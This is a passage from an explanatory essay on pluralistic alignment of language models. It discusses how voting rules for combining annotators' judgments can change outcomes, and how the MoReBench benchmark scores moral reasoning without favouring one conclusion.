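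Later work has built on the three aims. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) trains one small model to present several views, whereas an earlier method combined the outputs of several models. *Socially Grounded Agentic AI* (2026) objects that the aims say too little about how societies organise and contest values, including the role of power and institutions. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, asks evaluators to state both whose judgments define success and how the model should respond to disagreement. For example, an evaluator might ask for the range of reasonable answers within one country, a combination the survey considers promising.

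A test of steerability also has to examine how a model reaches its answers. *Whose Alignment?* (2026) studied whether models follow the decision policies of different organisations. In one domain, models were about equally accurate in their outputs even though they differed widely in how well their decision process matched the policy. Similarly, a model told to judge as Karim could reach Karim's decision to turn back through Jonas's reasoning, by overestimating the risk.

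### Choosing the voters and the voting rule

A model that gives everyone the same answer needs a way to combine people's judgments. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) recommends social choice theory, the study of how groups can make decisions. It points out that developers already combine people's preferences when they train a model on many annotators' choices, but usually without stating or defending the rule they use to do it.

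The rule can determine the result. In one of their examples, with the options renamed, 23 people rank three answers. Four rank them P, Q, R; four rank them P, R, Q; nine Q, R, P; four R, P, Q; and two R, Q, P.

| Rule | How it works here | Winner |
|---|---|---|
| Borda count | First place earns two points and second place earns one. R gets 25, Q gets 24 and P gets 20. | R |
| Instant runoff | R has the fewest first places, so it drops out. P then beats Q by 12 votes to 11. | P |
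| Ranked pairs | Majorities prefer P to Q (12–11), Q to R (13–10) and R to P (15–8). Dropping the narrowest majority breaks the circle. | Q |

The three rules give different answers, even though each counts everyone equally and nobody has misunderstood anything. Adding annotators wouldn't change this if their rankings divided in the same way.

Conitzer and colleagues propose asking a jury to rank a model's possible responses, combining the rankings with a stated rule, and training the model on the result. Developers could also predict how a representative sample of people would rate each response, then combine the predictions. The people affected could elect representatives, or developers could select jurors as some governments select citizens' assemblies. These methods give developers a way to choose whose judgments count, whereas group-by-group scoring only shows how well a model serves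 each group.

Social choice theory also shows that some voting rules are a poor fit for comparing reasons. Suppose 100 people vote for the best reason in the eight-word post, and 30 choose A's, 30 choose B's and 40 choose C's. C's reason wins, even if everyone who voted for A's or B's would prefer either of those nearly identical reasons to C's. Some voting rules prevent near-duplicates from splitting the vote like this. Under the Borda count, which some common training methods use implicitly, near-duplicates can instead help their own side. Suppose 60 people prefer C's reason to A's and 40 prefer A's to C's. With two options, first place earns one point, so C's wins by 60 to 40. If B's reason is added and everyone ranks it just below A's, first place earns two points and second place earns one. A's then wins by 140 to 120, even though most people prefer C's.

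People who care about the outcome may also exaggerate. If two people rate a response 6 out of 10 and a third thinks it deserves a 3, the average is 5. The third person can pull it down to 4 by reporting 0. The median stays at 6 either way, so it gives that person no reason to exaggerate.

Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that when there are at least three options, no method of combining rankings can meet a short list of attractive conditions without letting one person dictate the result. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) describes more recent results on when methods of training models on human feedback violate such conditions. These results can rule out some methods for a particular purpose, but people still have to decide which conditions matter most.

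### Judging moral reasoning without requiring one conclusion

MoReBench is meant to score a response's reasoning without choosing between conclusions. Fifty-three people with training or professional experience in moral philosophy wrote 23,018 criteria for its 1,000 scenarios. Each criterion has a weight from −3 to 3. In the expedition case, a response earns credit for explaining that turning back could jeopardise a life-saving treatment (3), for considering the loss of grant funding (2), and for reaching a clear conclusion (3). It loses credit for recommending that the team leave Alex behind (−3).

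Experts were instructed to be as "theory-neutral as possible" and to write criteria that most good responses would meet, whichever side they took. A second expert then revised each set. These reviewers could add or reword criteria, suggest other weights, and remove criteria that relied on claims many moral philosophers reject. They had to explain removals, and the research team checked the result. The experts thus handled disagreements by revising the criteria, and the finished rubric has one set of criteria and weights. Two experts later agreed well on whether responses met the criteria (kappa = 0.75), but that figure doesn't show whether they would have chosen the same criteria.

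To test for bias towards one conclusion, the researchers had experts write strong arguments for both sides of 30 cases. One group argued for a randomly assigned side of each case, and its arguments scored 0.53 on average. A second group argued for the opposite side and its arguments averaged 0.55, a difference that was not statistically significant. But this comparison could miss a consistent bias. Suppose arguments for cautious conclusions averaged 0.60 under the criteria and arguments for bold ones averaged 0.48. Random assignment would give each group a mixture of both, so each group would average about 0.54. Comparing the cautious arguments with the bold ones would reveal the gap.

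Even a benchmark that was fair to both conclusions could favour some moral views. The expedition rubric deducts three points for claiming that one option is universally correct. Someone who believes that a leader must never risk a climber's life for research would lose those points for stating that belief plainly. A defender of the rubric could answer that it rewards awareness of other considerations, and that a model can mention the grant money without giving it any weight. It is reasonable to want that awareness from an adviser, but rewarding it still reflects a view about what good moral reasoning looks like.

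A smaller set, MoReBench-Theory, tests steerable pluralism. Experts wrote criteria for 150 scenarios under five ethical theories, and the researchers told models which theory to use. The models, all from 2025, averaged 65.9% on Kantian ethics and 64.8% on utilitarianism, but 58.0% on Aristotelian virtue ethics. Each theory had its own criteria, so the virtue ethics criteria may have been harder to meet.

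All guidelines favor one side to some extent. An instruction to highlight words in a post, for instance, gives annotators no way to record an objection that depends on who wrote the post. Sorensen and colleagues accept that pluralism may never be completely neutral, but think it can still be fairer than giving one answer. Researchers can reduce the problem by having people with opposing views draft separate guidelines and checking whether the choice of guidelines changes which model ranks highest.

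### Where numbers should and shouldn't decide

Pluralists still have to exclude some judgments. Few people would want a benchmark to treat leaving Alex behind as reasonable, yet somebody may reject any rule that excludes it. A pluralist can reply that people who disagree about the best answer often agree about the worst ones, as Ines and Karim presumably would here. This reply doesn't help when people disagree about what to exclude. MoReBench's instructions discuss whether one parent should tolerate the other's occasional punishment of their child, and leave it to the experts to decide whether some conduct is always unacceptable. In such cases, researchers can at least publish the rule, name who chose it, and report the scores with and without it.

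Expertise is a good reason to weight votes unequally when a question has a factual answer. If people's errors are independent and both answers are equally likely beforehand, the best weight for someone who is right with probability q is log(q/(1 − q)). A doctor who is right 90% of the time about whether a climber will become seriously ill gets a weight of 2.20, and a climber who is right 60% of the time gets 0.41. The doctor should therefore outweigh five such climbers who all give the opposite answer, but not six.

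The formula can't help decide how much risk the research justifies, because nobody has a record of being right about that. A doctor may know better than others what severe altitude sickness is like, and that knowledge should inform the team's decision, but it doesn't give the doctor's values extra weight. Facts and values are harder to separate in law, because legal experts know what earlier courts decided but often have to apply words such as "reasonable", which involve values. Judges' rulings bind people partly because the law gives judges authority, so a benchmark can use those rulings to test knowledge of the law without treating them as the best moral reasoning.

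Conitzer and colleagues leave open whether the democratic norm of equal votes should apply to AI training. Equal votes are easiest to defend when a decision affects everyone and nobody has special knowledge. MoReBench relies on specialists instead, and 83% of its experts came from the United States, the United Kingdom or Canada. Training in philosophy may help people notice considerations and spot bad arguments, but it less clearly entitles them to decide how much each consideration should count.

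Counting more people doesn't settle that either. Xu and Jurgens find that most fairness evaluations in research on annotator disagreement report gaps between groups without specifying what would count as fair. They also argue that merging people's judgments is a moral choice as well as a technical one. If 60% of people would turn back, someone who thinks the majority should decide has a reason to turn back, but someone who thinks the decision belongs to Alex can accept that figure and still disregard it.
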